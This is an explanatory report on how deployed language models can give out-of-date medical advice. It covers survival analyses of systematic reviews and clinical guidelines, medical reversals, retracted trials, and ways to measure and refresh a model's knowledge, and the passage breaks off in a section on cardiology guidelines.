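# Out-of-date medical knowledge in deployed language models: estimating the harm and keeping advice current

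## What it means for a model's medical advice to be out of date

Developers train a language model on text collected up to some date. Medicine keeps changing after that date. Researchers finish new trials, medical societies rewrite their guidelines, and regulators add warnings to drug labels. A model that answers from its training alone can then repeat advice that was sound when the text was collected but that doctors have since dropped.

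### How medical knowledge gets into a model

During training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. Dolma, the openly published text collection used to train the OLMo models, contains around three trillion tokens, according to *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models. If many passages state that a certain antibiotic treats a certain infection, the model becomes more likely to recommend that antibiotic when a user asks about the infection.

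A model's weights blend a 2006 textbook chapter with the 2016 article that contradicts it, rather than storing each guideline separately with its year.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change and which answers without looking anything up. Its knowledge age is the time between the cutoff and the moment someone asks it a question, so it grows until someone replaces the model. For example, a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2025 has a knowledge age of eighteen months at the end of December 2026. Developers publish cutoff dates for many models, but the published date is only a first estimate of how current a model's medical knowledge is.

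One reason a model can give outdated advice is that old findings have had longer to spread. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma for the title of every medical review in their collection and found that mentions fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews, which had the most, to the latest. They suggest that this repetition fixes older conclusions more firmly in the weights, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, a model can give advice that experts had already replaced well before its cutoff, because the replacement appeared in a few hundred documents and the original in many thousands.

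*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems. External concept drift is the gap that develops after training, as medical knowledge changes and the model's weights do not. Internal knowledge conflict is present from the start, because the training text contains both old and new recommendations and the model may treat them as equally valid. A later training cutoff closes the gap for a while but does much less to resolve the conflict, since the old recommendations are still in the training text.

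The user usually cannot see either problem. A textbook has its year on the title page, but a model writes in the same confident present tense whether the underlying text dates from last year or from 2004. In the tests by Vladika and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mostly used phrases like "studies have shown" without naming a study. Other models did name studies, but many of the Cochrane reviews they cited were a decade old. Asking the model for a date helps only somewhat, because the model predicts the date from the same weights as the advice.

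In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the 908 answers pointed the patient to a medical professional. These referrals are useful general advice, but they don't warn the patient that a recommendation may have changed.

### What changes, and who changes it

Clinical trials supply the evidence, and researchers publish the results in journals. Because trials often disagree, other researchers write systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the trials on one question using a set method. The best-known producer is Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new trials appear.

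Specialty societies such as the American Diabetes Association and public bodies such as the World Health Organization issue guidelines that turn evidence into instructions about whom to treat, with what, and at what threshold. Some revisions replace a whole treatment. For example, Wu and colleagues cite the guidelines for people infected with both HIV and hepatitis C, which moved from regimens built on the drug ribavirin to safer and more effective ones. Other revisions are subtler, such as when guidance on whether a diabetic patient is taking too much long-acting insulin shifted from a fixed dose to signs such as glucose trends and the risk of low blood sugar.

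A drug label is the official document that sets out a medicine's approved uses, doses, interactions and risks. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the label and the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency can require changes after the drug is on sale. The boxed warning is the most prominent safety warning on a US prescription label.

Superseded advice is advice that was once accepted but that its source has since replaced, restricted or withdrawn. The source matters because a trial, a review, a guideline and a label on the same treatment can change years apart, and someone has to decide which of them counts.

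### Revision rate and survival

Suppose a hospital keeps a list of 100 recommendations, and each year 10% of the original recommendations that remain change. This 10% is the revision rate. After one year 90 of the originals remain, after two years 81, and after three about 73. In general, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the revision rate. A plot of that share against time is a survival curve, a tool borrowed from studies of how long patients live. The median survival is the time it takes for half the recommendations to change, here about 6.6 years.

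A second hospital's list might lose 25 recommendations in the first year and five in each year after that. It would have lost 50 by the end of year six, so its median survival is close to the first hospital's. But a model with a knowledge age of one year would be out of date on 25 items from the second list and only ten from the first. The early part of the curve matters more than the median for anyone who replaces a model every year or two.

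The choice of denominator also matters, because a curve can include only the changes that somebody looked for. Of the 16,501 Cochrane reviews that Vladika and colleagues collected, 12,122 had never been updated. The rest formed 1,535 groups, each covering a question that reviewers had examined at least twice. The verdict changed in 512 of those groups, which is a third of the re-examined questions but under 4% of all the questions in the collection. Neither figure is an annual rate, and nobody knows how many of the 12,122 conclusions that were never updated would hold up if re-examined.

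### Harmful when stale, and merely stale

In 2001, a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit found that keeping blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre reduced illness and deaths. A second trial at the same centre, in 1,200 medical patients, found less illness but no fewer deaths. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, the protocol for a later pooled analysis, reports that many professional organisations recommended the practice, largely because of these two trials, and that it was adopted fairly quickly. *Quantity Over Quality*, an article on hospital quality measures, reports that the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists recommended it in 2007 and the American Diabetes Association in 2008, both citing grade A evidence.

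NICE-SUGAR, a large international trial, later randomly assigned adults who were likely to need three or more days of intensive care to a tight blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a conventional target of 180 mg/dL or less. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators, 2009) reports that tight control raised the risk of death from any cause within 90 days by 2.6 percentage points, or one extra death for every 38 patients treated. If the trial's result carries over, a unit that followed the old advice for 1,000 such patients would see about 26 additional deaths.

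This is a medical reversal, in which a later, better trial shows that a practice in use is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. It also shows that guidelines can lag behind trials. The trial appeared in March 2009, and the American College of Physicians issued its guideline against tight control in 2011. For about two years, a model built to follow guidelines and a model built to follow trials could have given opposite answers, even though each was up to date with its source.

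The harm from the old advice depended on who had followed it. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units there had never adopted tight glucose control, despite the recommendations, and that their practice before the trial already matched its conventional arm.

The other case is much milder. Doctors have long asked whether months of low-dose antibiotics prevent further urinary tract infections in children who get them repeatedly. The 2011 Cochrane review concluded that the question needed large, properly randomised trials. The 2019 update found that long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat infections, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against a greater risk of resistant bacteria. A model's answer based on the 2011 review would be that the evidence is insufficient. That answer is out of date, but a parent who relied on it would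 miss only a small, uncertain benefit that carries its own risk.

The collection by Vladika and colleagues would count each kind of case as one changed verdict. The mild kind is common there. Of the 512 questions whose verdict changed, 237 previously had the answer "not enough information" and 160 have it now. An outdated "not enough information" can still do harm by hiding that a treatment works or that it doesn't, but it rarely sends anyone towards something dangerous the way the glucose targets did.

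### Who asks

Out-of-date medical advice from models could now reach a very large number of people. In January 2026, one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked it about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so each day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). By July, the weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

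*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% use them for information about treatments, where outdated advice is most likely to matter. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Only 5% of users called the information unhelpful, but users have no easy way to tell when advice they found helpful is five years old.

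People often see a clinician after getting medical advice from AI, and the clinician may correct an out-of-date answer. In a poll by the health policy group KFF, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit within the past 30 days because of what the AI told them, or about 14 million US adults by its projection.

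Clinicians may also be asking a model. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Most of that use is not for treatment advice, but 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

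The best picture of what clinicians ask comes from a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the study covered 270 million queries from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, reports that a third of the queries concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, and that between 35% and 88%, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Doctors are least likely to spot an old recommendation on questions outside their field. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

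### Four kinds of deployment

A model with the same weights can be more or less likely to give out-of-date advice depending on the system it is deployed in. Retrieval matters a lot here. It means finding documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read before it answers. The table lists deployments from most to least likely to give out-of-date advice.

| Deployment | What the answer draws on | What brings it up to date |
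|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model running offline | Weights alone | The operator installs a newer model |
| Model called without search | Weights alone | The customer switches to a newer version |
| Assistant that may or may not search | Weights, plus web pages when a search runs | A search, or a new model from the developer |
| Clinical tool tied to a document collection | Retrieved documents, read by a model | The vendor renews the collection |

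Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Running one takes little equipment. Vladika and colleagues, for example, ran two biomedical models on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A clinic with poor internet access or strict privacy rules has good reasons to run its own copy. But the developer cannot recall or update a copy on someone else's machine, and the copy's knowledge age can grow for years without anybody noticing.

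A company that builds its own health app on a model developer's API usually starts by calling a model without search. Reis used the four models this way, with no instruction except to be a helpful assistant. The developer may release better models every few months, but the app stays on the old one until the company changes the setting.

When an assistant decides for itself whether to search the web, the risk of out-of-date advice varies from question to question. A patient who asks about the same drug twice may get one answer based on current web pages and another based on weights that are a year or more old. Anyone estimating harm has to know how often the assistant searches when asked medical questions.

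OpenEvidence belongs to the last group, and the *JAMA* journals license content to it. The model's own cutoff matters less in a tool like this if the collection holds the current guideline, the search finds it, and the model follows it over what it learned in training. How often all three happen has to be measured. Failures could affect many patients, since the company counted a million consultations with verified physicians on one day in March 2026, according to MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* (2026).

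### The order of the work

Anyone responsible for one of these systems first has to measure how fast reviews, guidelines and labels change in the fields that users ask about. Revision rates don't show what advice a particular model gives, so the next step is to measure the model's real knowledge age and how much superseded advice it still gives in a closed-book test, where it answers from its weights alone with no documents supplied. An estimate of harm combines both sets of figures with how many people ask, how many act on the answer and how badly the old advice can hurt them.

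It makes sense to choose a remedy only after that. One remedy is retrieval, in which the model reads from a collection of documents when it answers. Another is an expiry warning, a notice on an answer or product that the advice may be out of date or should not be used after a given date. A third is the update cadence, or how often the model or its documents are renewed. Each renewal needs its own check, since a newer model may have learned the latest guideline and still repeat an older one.

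## Measuring how fast trial evidence and systematic reviews change

Guidelines rest largely on clinical trials and the systematic reviews that pool them, so measuring change starts there. Published figures differ widely because researchers have counted different events. One team found that half of reviews showed signs of needing an update within about five and a half years, while another found that fewer than 3% of updates brought a major change of conclusion. Someone who uses the wrong figure will badly misjudge how much of a model's knowledge is out of date.

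### A survival analysis of 100 reviews

The longer of the two estimates comes from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007), a survival analysis by Shojania, Sampson and colleagues of 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005. Each review pooled randomised or near-randomised trials of a particular drug, device or procedure, and all had appeared in ACP Journal Club, a digest that selects research for practising doctors. The median review covered 13 trials and 2,663 patients. For each review, the team looked for newer evidence and recorded the time from publication to the first sign that the review needed updating, which they called a signal.

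The researchers found a signal for 57 of the 100 reviews. That share alone is hard to interpret, because a signal had only a year or two to appear for a review from 2005, but more than a decade for one from 1995. Survival analysis accounts for this by counting each review only for the years in which the researchers could watch it. The median survival without a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years).

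The early part of the curve is steeper than you would expect from the median. Seven of the reviews already had a signal on the day they came out, 15 had one within a year and 23 within two years.

Cardiovascular reviews went out of date faster than reviews on other topics. Among reviews with no signal yet, a cardiovascular review was about 2.7 times as likely to get one at any given time, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 5.3. Reviews whose original trials disagreed with one another also went out of date faster (a ratio of 2.15). But nothing the team examined about the original reviews predicted which of them would get a signal within two years, so an operator can't identify the ones that will go out of date early by sorting reviews by type.

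### What counted as a signal

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) published their rules separately in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, which describes two ways to identify a signal. For the numerical one, they added the new trials to the old pooled result and checked the review's primary outcomes and any figures for deaths. They counted a signal if a result gained or lost statistical significance, or if the effect size changed by at least half. For example, a treatment that cut deaths by 30% in the original review and by 10% after the update would count. A change from p = 0.041 to p = 0.059 would not, because the team ignored changes between two borderline results.

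The other method compared the wording of conclusions. The researchers placed each review's conclusion on a five-point scale from definitely effective, through possibly effective and uncertain, to definitely ineffective. They then compared it with what large new trials, newer reviews, guidelines and textbooks had concluded about the same treatment. They counted a shift of one position as a major change and a shift of two or more as potentially invalidating, meaning that clinicians should no longer act on the review. New evidence that a treatment's harms outweighed its benefits, or that another treatment was clearly better, also counted as potentially invalidating.

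Many signals were mild. A 2002 review found that adding dipyridamole to aspirin gave no significant further reduction in strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06). Adding a 2006 trial changed the pooled odds ratio only slightly, to 0.90 (0.81 to 0.99), but this counted as a signal because the result had become significant. In another case, a 1997 review supported the steroid dexamethasone for children with some kinds of bacterial meningitis, and a 2002 trial found that it roughly halved the risk of death in adults. The advice about children still stood, so a model that relied on the 1997 review would only have missed a treatment for adults.

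Only eight of the 100 reviews had a potentially invalidating signal. *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* (2007), a companion document, describes all eight. In three of them, later evidence showed no benefit from a treatment that the review had endorsed: calcium to prevent pre-eclampsia, intravenous immunoglobulin for sepsis, and metformin as a first choice to bring on ovulation in polycystic ovary syndrome.

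A 2001 Cochrane review estimated one extra death for every 17 critically ill patients treated with albumin, a protein solution. A later trial in 6,933 patients found no difference in deaths, and the pooled relative risk fell from 1.68 to 1.04.

Hormone therapy after menopause did the most obvious harm. A 1997 review found no clear evidence that it raised or lowered the risk of heart disease. Investigators stopped the Women's Health Initiative trial early in 2002. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the trial found seven more coronary events, eight more strokes, eight more lung clots and eight more invasive breast cancers, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

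In seven of these eight cases the signal came within about three years of publication, and in four within 18 months. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the team could not follow the newest reviews long enough to catch late reversals. Still, these cases give no reason to assume that the dangerous changes come long after a review is published.

### How old a review is when it comes out

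Reviewers search for trials, then spend months extracting data, writing and going through peer review. Shojania's team found a median gap of 1.4 years between a review's last search and its appearance in the indexes that doctors search. The gap was two years or more for a quarter of reviews. Cochrane reviews took a median of 0.6 years from search to publication, and reviews in other journals took 1.3 years.

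This lag accounts for much of the early failure. Counted from the last search, only 4% of reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. Counted from publication, the shares were 15% and 23%. For example, a 2003 review in the *Lancet* concluded that the drug acetylcysteine protects the kidneys of patients who receive X-ray contrast dye. Another trial had come out about two months before the review appeared, and adding that trial made the result no longer statistically significant.

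The lag between a review's search and its indexing adds to a model's knowledge age. A model with a June 2025 cutoff has a knowledge age of 18 months in December 2026, but a review indexed just before the cutoff would typically be based on a search from early 2024, so the evidence behind the answer is almost three years old. Retrieval removes the 18 months but not the lag, because even a newly indexed review is about 17 months behind the trials.

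An operator who keeps a collection of reviews should therefore record the date of each review's last search as well as its publication date. Reviews usually report the search date. Bastian, Doust, Clarke and Glasziou checked a set of Cochrane reviews in 2011 and found that 92.7% gave it clearly.

### How often an update changes the conclusion

The much lower estimate comes from the same set of reviews. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019) followed the 177 Cochrane reviews flagged as "updated" in 2003. They compared the conclusions before and after the update and agreed that five reviews (2.8%) had changed in a major way. With only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

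Other studies found rates in the same range. Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010), in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, found that two of 101 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth changed their conclusions at the first update. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, found eight changed conclusions among 204 updates of reviews from 2010. The highest rate is from French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, who compared the Cochrane library of 1998 with that of 2002 and found 23 changed conclusions among 254 updated reviews.

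| Source | Event counted | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* | Any signal that an update is due | 57 of 100 | Up to about ten years |
| *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* | Signal that clinicians should stop acting on the review | 8 of 100 | Up to about ten years |
| French and colleagues | Changed conclusion | 23 of 254 | Four years |
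| Bashir and colleagues | Changed conclusion | 8 of 204 | One update, after a median of 35 months |
| Bastian and colleagues | Major change of conclusion | 5 of 177 | One update, in 2003 |
| Jaidee and colleagues | Changed conclusion | 2 of 101 | First update, after a median of 3.3 years |

Most of the gap between the top row and the rest arises because the researchers counted different things. A signal that an update is due is a much looser criterion than a changed conclusion. In the pregnancy reviews, new trials altered the main numerical result in 54 cases, but changed statistical significance in ten of those and the conclusion in two.

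A review's conclusions can also change when the statistical significance of its primary outcome does not. French and colleagues found this in ten of the 14 changed conclusions they could analyse in detail, mostly because the new evidence concerned another outcome. A monitoring system that tracked only the significance of the primary outcome would have missed those ten changes.

The length of follow-up also matters. Shojania's team could follow its oldest reviews for more than ten years, whereas a single Cochrane update usually covers about three. For many years, Cochrane also asked reviewers to update every two years whether or not there was new evidence. About a third of the reviews that French and colleagues examined had been updated with a new search that added no studies. Counting these reviews lowers the percentage whose conclusions changed.

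If we count only the eight potentially invalidating signals, the survival analysis gives 8%, close to the 9% that French's team found over four years. The periods differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests the two lines of research don't really contradict each other.

The Cochrane percentages cover only updated reviews, and many reviews are not updated. By the end of 2018, the ongoing reviews in Bastian and colleagues' set had gone a median of seven years without an update, and 36 of the 150 had gone ten years or more. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, the most recent count, found that 63.3% of 8,141 reviews of treatments had no update at all, and the others had waited a median of 57 months.

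Reviewers also don't reliably get to the important questions first. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, the eight reviews whose conclusions changed had waited a median of 48 months for their update, compared with 33 months for those whose conclusions stayed the same. French's team pointed out that the bias could go in either direction, since authors might hurry when they know of an important new trial or might be too busy to act on it. So 2.8% fairly describes the reviews that were updated in 2003, but it is a guess for those that weren't.

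Vladika and colleagues found changes in a third of re-examined questions. That share should be higher than a figure for one update, because it includes mild changes and the versions compared can be many years apart.

An old review can still be correct, so its age alone doesn't show whether it has become misleading. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) advises judging each review separately instead of updating on a fixed schedule. One of its examples is a 2001 review of rehydration solution for children with diarrhoea, which led the World Health Organization to recommend a new formula. The formula was adopted worldwide, and the question was settled. Another example is a review of steroids for women in preterm labour, which also seemed settled until 2015, when a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment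 increased deaths among newborns. That finding made the review misleading.

All of these estimates are old. The reviews in the survival analysis date from 1995 to 2005, and researchers now run far more trials. Bastian and colleagues note that the US trial registry grew from about 96,000 entries in 2010 to over 320,000 in late 2019. More trials could make reviews go out of date sooner. But the median number of studies per review in their set also rose from eight to 14, and a new trial shifts a large pool of evidence less than a small one. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the median today could be shorter or longer than 5.5 years.

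### Medical reversals

Another way to measure change is to count the practices that trials have overturned. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice and sorted them by whether the practice was new or already in use. Where a trial found an established practice no better than a lesser or older one, they looked for a systematic review that disagreed, and dropped the practice if they found one. That left 396 reversals.

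One of them concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs. A 2009 trial of about 2,500 stroke patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of the stocking group and 1% of the others.

The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. The other 1,373 trials tested new practices, which cannot be reversed because nobody was using them yet. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) did the same for three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals, which is 4% of all 1,542 trials and 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

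The 24% can't be read as the share of current medical practice that is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of established practices they have reason to doubt and seldom run another trial of well-supported ones. Nobody has a list of every practice in use, so the 396 can't be expressed as a share of them. The count also covers 15 years of publishing in a few journals, which favour large and surprising results.

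The count misses some reversals. American regulators approved the cancer drug olaratumab in 2016 based on a small trial, and thousands of patients received it before a larger trial found that it did not improve survival. The manufacturer then withdrew it. Olaratumab is not among the 64 because the larger trial had not appeared as a full article in the journals that Haslam and colleagues searched.

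For the same reason, cardiovascular medicine's 20% share of the 396 reversals is weak evidence of how fast the field changes, because the field may just have more trials. The ratio of 2.7 from the survival analysis is better evidence because it compares reviews with other reviews over time.

In the cancer study, the practices had been in use for a median of nine years (range one to 50) before the trial that reversed them. This gives a sense of how long text favouring an old practice can build up in a model's training data before the first correction appears.

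### Retracted trials

Journals sometimes retract trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database up to November 2024 (*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, *BMJ*, 2025). About 71% of the retractions involved a problem with the data, and 13% of the trials came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, but a quarter took about seven and a half years or longer.

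Calculating a retraction rate from this count would require the number of trials published over the same years. The US registry had 320,000 entries by 2019, which suggests that retractions affect well under 1% of trials. This comparison is rough, because only 249 of the retracted trials were registered at all and the registry also includes studies that were not randomised.

A few retracted trials can affect many reviews. Xu's team found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial, and recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted data. Statistical significance changed in 16.0% of the results, the direction of the effect in 8.4%, and both in 3.9%. These percentages apply only to reviews that contained a retracted trial, which most reviews presumably do not. Reviews with few trials were the most vulnerable. The team also traced 68 reviews with badly distorted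 conclusions to 157 guideline documents.

More than a third of the 847 reviews (324) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. The reviewers could have looked the trials up, but they missed or ignored the notices. A frozen model is in a worse position because it cannot look the trials up. It may have learned from the trial itself, the reviews that pooled it and the guidelines that cited those reviews, while the retraction is often a short notice on the journal's website. With comparatively little effort, an operator can check the sources in a retrieval collection against a retraction database every month.

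### Which figure to use

A company whose medical assistant draws on 400 systematic reviews should use the survival analysis to plan how much checking its staff will have to do. About 60 of the reviews will have a signal that they need updating within a year of publication, and about 92 will have one within two years. Staff should check the cardiovascular reviews first. Most of the 92 will need only a new caveat or a more precise estimate.

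The Cochrane updates are the better guide to how many conclusions have changed. If the company's staff updated all 400 reviews after three or four years, the published range of 2% to 9% implies that between 8 and 36 conclusions would change. The upper end is the safer assumption for fast-moving fields, because reviewers go a long time without revisiting some questions.

The figure most relevant to harm is the eight potentially invalidating signals in 100 reviews. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and the consequences of the eight range from taking a useless supplement to having extra strokes. Converting any of the shares to a yearly rate requires accounting for the length of follow-up, and guideline recommendations have their own survival curves.

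Reversals and retractions are most useful as lists, because each entry names a particular practice or trial that a tester can turn into a question to see whether the model still gives the old answer. A hospital cannot use either list to find out what percentage of its advice is out of date.

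## Measuring how fast clinical guidelines change

Clinical guidelines set out what doctors should do, so they are usually the best standard for judging whether a model's advice is out of date. Changes in guidelines don't always match changes in the evidence. A committee may leave a recommendation alone after a new trial because its members find the trial unconvincing, or rewrite one only to make it clearer. Published estimates of how long guideline advice lasts range from under a year to almost six years, mostly because researchers tracked different things and counted different things as a change.

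### Four Spanish guidelines, one recommendation at a time

Researchers in Spain studied four guidelines that the country's National Health System published in 2008 and 2009, on depression in adults, prostate cancer, preventing a second stroke, and childhood obesity. They randomly sampled 113 of the 249 recommendations and repeated the literature searches to find research published since. The new searches covered about four years and returned 39,136 references. After two rounds of screening, 69 remained that could justify revising a sampled recommendation. The researchers called these key references and counted a recommendation as out of date from the date its first key reference was published.

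By that test, 92.0% of the recommendations were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The share of valid recommendations fell fastest at the start, as it did for systematic reviews, dropping eight percentage points in the first year and three and a half in the fourth. More than half were still valid after four years, so the median survival must be longer than that.

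The measured time began at the original literature search, so it includes the lag before publication, which also matters for reviews. The search for the stroke guideline began in 2007, and the guideline came out in 2009.

After four years, 25 of the 113 recommendations (22.1%) needed updating. Only one, on drug treatment for depression, had changed direction, meaning the evidence now supported the opposite advice. Two-thirds of the key references changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. A model that had memorised all four guidelines would by then have given doctors advice in the wrong direction on one of the 113 recommendations. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as 5%. On the other 24 outdated recommendations, the model could still have been wrong about which patients to treat, or stated its advice with too much confidence.

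The judges also disagreed about what counted as decisive new evidence. Two clinical experts and a methodologist assessed each reference, and agreement between the clinicians and the methodologist was between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences in online meetings, so another panel could have reached a figure noticeably different from 22% using the same references. Anyone who marks a model's answers as current or out of date will face the same difficulty, so at least two people should mark each answer independently and report how often they agreed.

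Recommendations that had attracted many new studies were more likely to need updating, and made up 18 of the 25 that did. Topic and purpose made no detectable difference. An operator can therefore use the number of new trials on a question to decide what to check first.

The exercise took 43 people about 1,170 hours, more time than most operators could spare. Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, used the same sample to test less laborious methods. A simplified search returned about a third as many references and found 22 of the 25 outdated recommendations. A search of a database of studies that experts had already selected from more than 120 journals found only ten, mainly because most of the missing key references had appeared in journals the database did not cover. An operator who relies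 on alerts from a few leading journals would probably have similar gaps.

### Counting whole guidelines

Earlier researchers asked when a whole guideline goes out of date. In *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) assessed 17 guidelines from a US federal agency that were still in circulation. They surveyed members of the original panels and searched for evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team could not decide about the last. They found that 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6). They advised checking guidelines every three years.

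The figures are similar for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England and Wales. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) gives the median life of NICE guidelines as about 60 months, and about 86% were still up to date three years after publication.

These figures are close to the Spanish ones, but they are for whole guidelines rather than individual recommendations. Suppose a guideline has 50 recommendations, and each has an independent 8% chance of going out of date in the first year. The chance that all 50 are still current after a year is 0.92^50, or under 2%. Recommendations in one guideline tend to change together, so the real chance is higher, but it would still be far below the share of whole guidelines that researchers reported as valid after three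 years. Those researchers must have accepted a good deal of change before calling a guideline out of date. A model can therefore give superseded advice on several points from a guideline that still counts as valid.

A new edition of a guideline may contain mostly old advice. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) compared nine NICE guidelines with their first updates, which came out a median of 7.2 years later. Of the 1,106 original recommendations, 783 (71%) had no formal review of their evidence during the update. The committees reviewed 229, of which they replaced 78, deleted 124 and left 27 unchanged. The 202 replaced or deleted recommendations were 88% of those reviewed but only 18% of the originals. Neither percentage is the share that had gone out of date, because the committees presumably chose to review the parts where they expected changes.

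Where the committees gave a reason for replacing a recommendation, 21 of 33 reasons were new evidence and 11 were changes in writing style. Software that compares the text of two editions would count both kinds of change. It would usually find no explanation for a change, since the updated guidelines explained only 81 of 296.

The fertility guideline's advice on hormones after IVF is an example of a real change. The 2004 edition told doctors to inform women that either human chorionic gonadotrophin or progesterone improves pregnancy rates. The 2013 edition recommended only progesterone, because new evidence showed that human chorionic gonadotrophin was not useful for this purpose. A model trained on both editions might still offer women either hormone.

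### Guidelines under constant watch

The publisher of a living guideline keeps looking for new evidence and revises individual recommendations without waiting to redo the whole document. NICE ran its COVID-19 guidance this way from March 2020, with weekly literature searches and monthly checks on trials in progress. McFarlane and colleagues followed the recommendations in all 26 COVID-19 guidelines until the end of August 2022. They counted 1,182 recommendations, treating each revised version as a new one.

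The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, or about two years. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, and a quarter ended within 161 days. Recommendations on other treatments, such as respiratory support, lasted a median of 775 days. On average, NICE published an update 29 days after deciding that one was needed.

Constant monitoring shortens the measured life of a recommendation even if the evidence changes no faster. If a trial overturns a recommendation 14 months after publication, a committee that rewrites its guideline every five years would leave the old advice in force for 60 months, while a constantly monitored "living" guideline would replace it after about 15. The faster correction helps doctors who look up the guideline, but it doesn't help a frozen model.

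The study also counted a recommendation as changed when NICE only added a hyperlink or clarified a sentence. Recommendations with these minor edits lasted a median of only 100 days, but they were too few to explain the overall result. The median for major changes alone was also 739 days.

The pandemic affected these figures in two ways. First, COVID-19 was a new disease with no existing evidence, and trials appeared very quickly, which shortened the life of drug advice. Second, more than half the recommendations (620) concerned how to organise services. Many of these were probably withdrawn because the emergency ended, and the team counted a withdrawal as a major update. For treatments other than drugs, the median and the 75th percentile were both 775 days, which suggests that NICE ended many recommendations on the same day.

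The 739 days therefore mostly reflect how long emergency arrangements lasted, so they are a poor guide for asthma or diabetes. The 335 days are more useful as a pessimistic case for a field where new drug trials arrive every few weeks. If a model's cutoff fell on the day NICE published a set of such recommendations, about half of them would have been changed or removed 11 months later.

### Cardiology, gastroenterology and cancer

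Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked whether each class I recommendation in 11 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association was kept in the next version. Class I is the grade for treatments and procedures that doctors should use. Of 619 recommendations, 495 (80.0%) were kept, 57 (9.2%) were weakened or reversed, and 67 (10.8%) had no counterpart.

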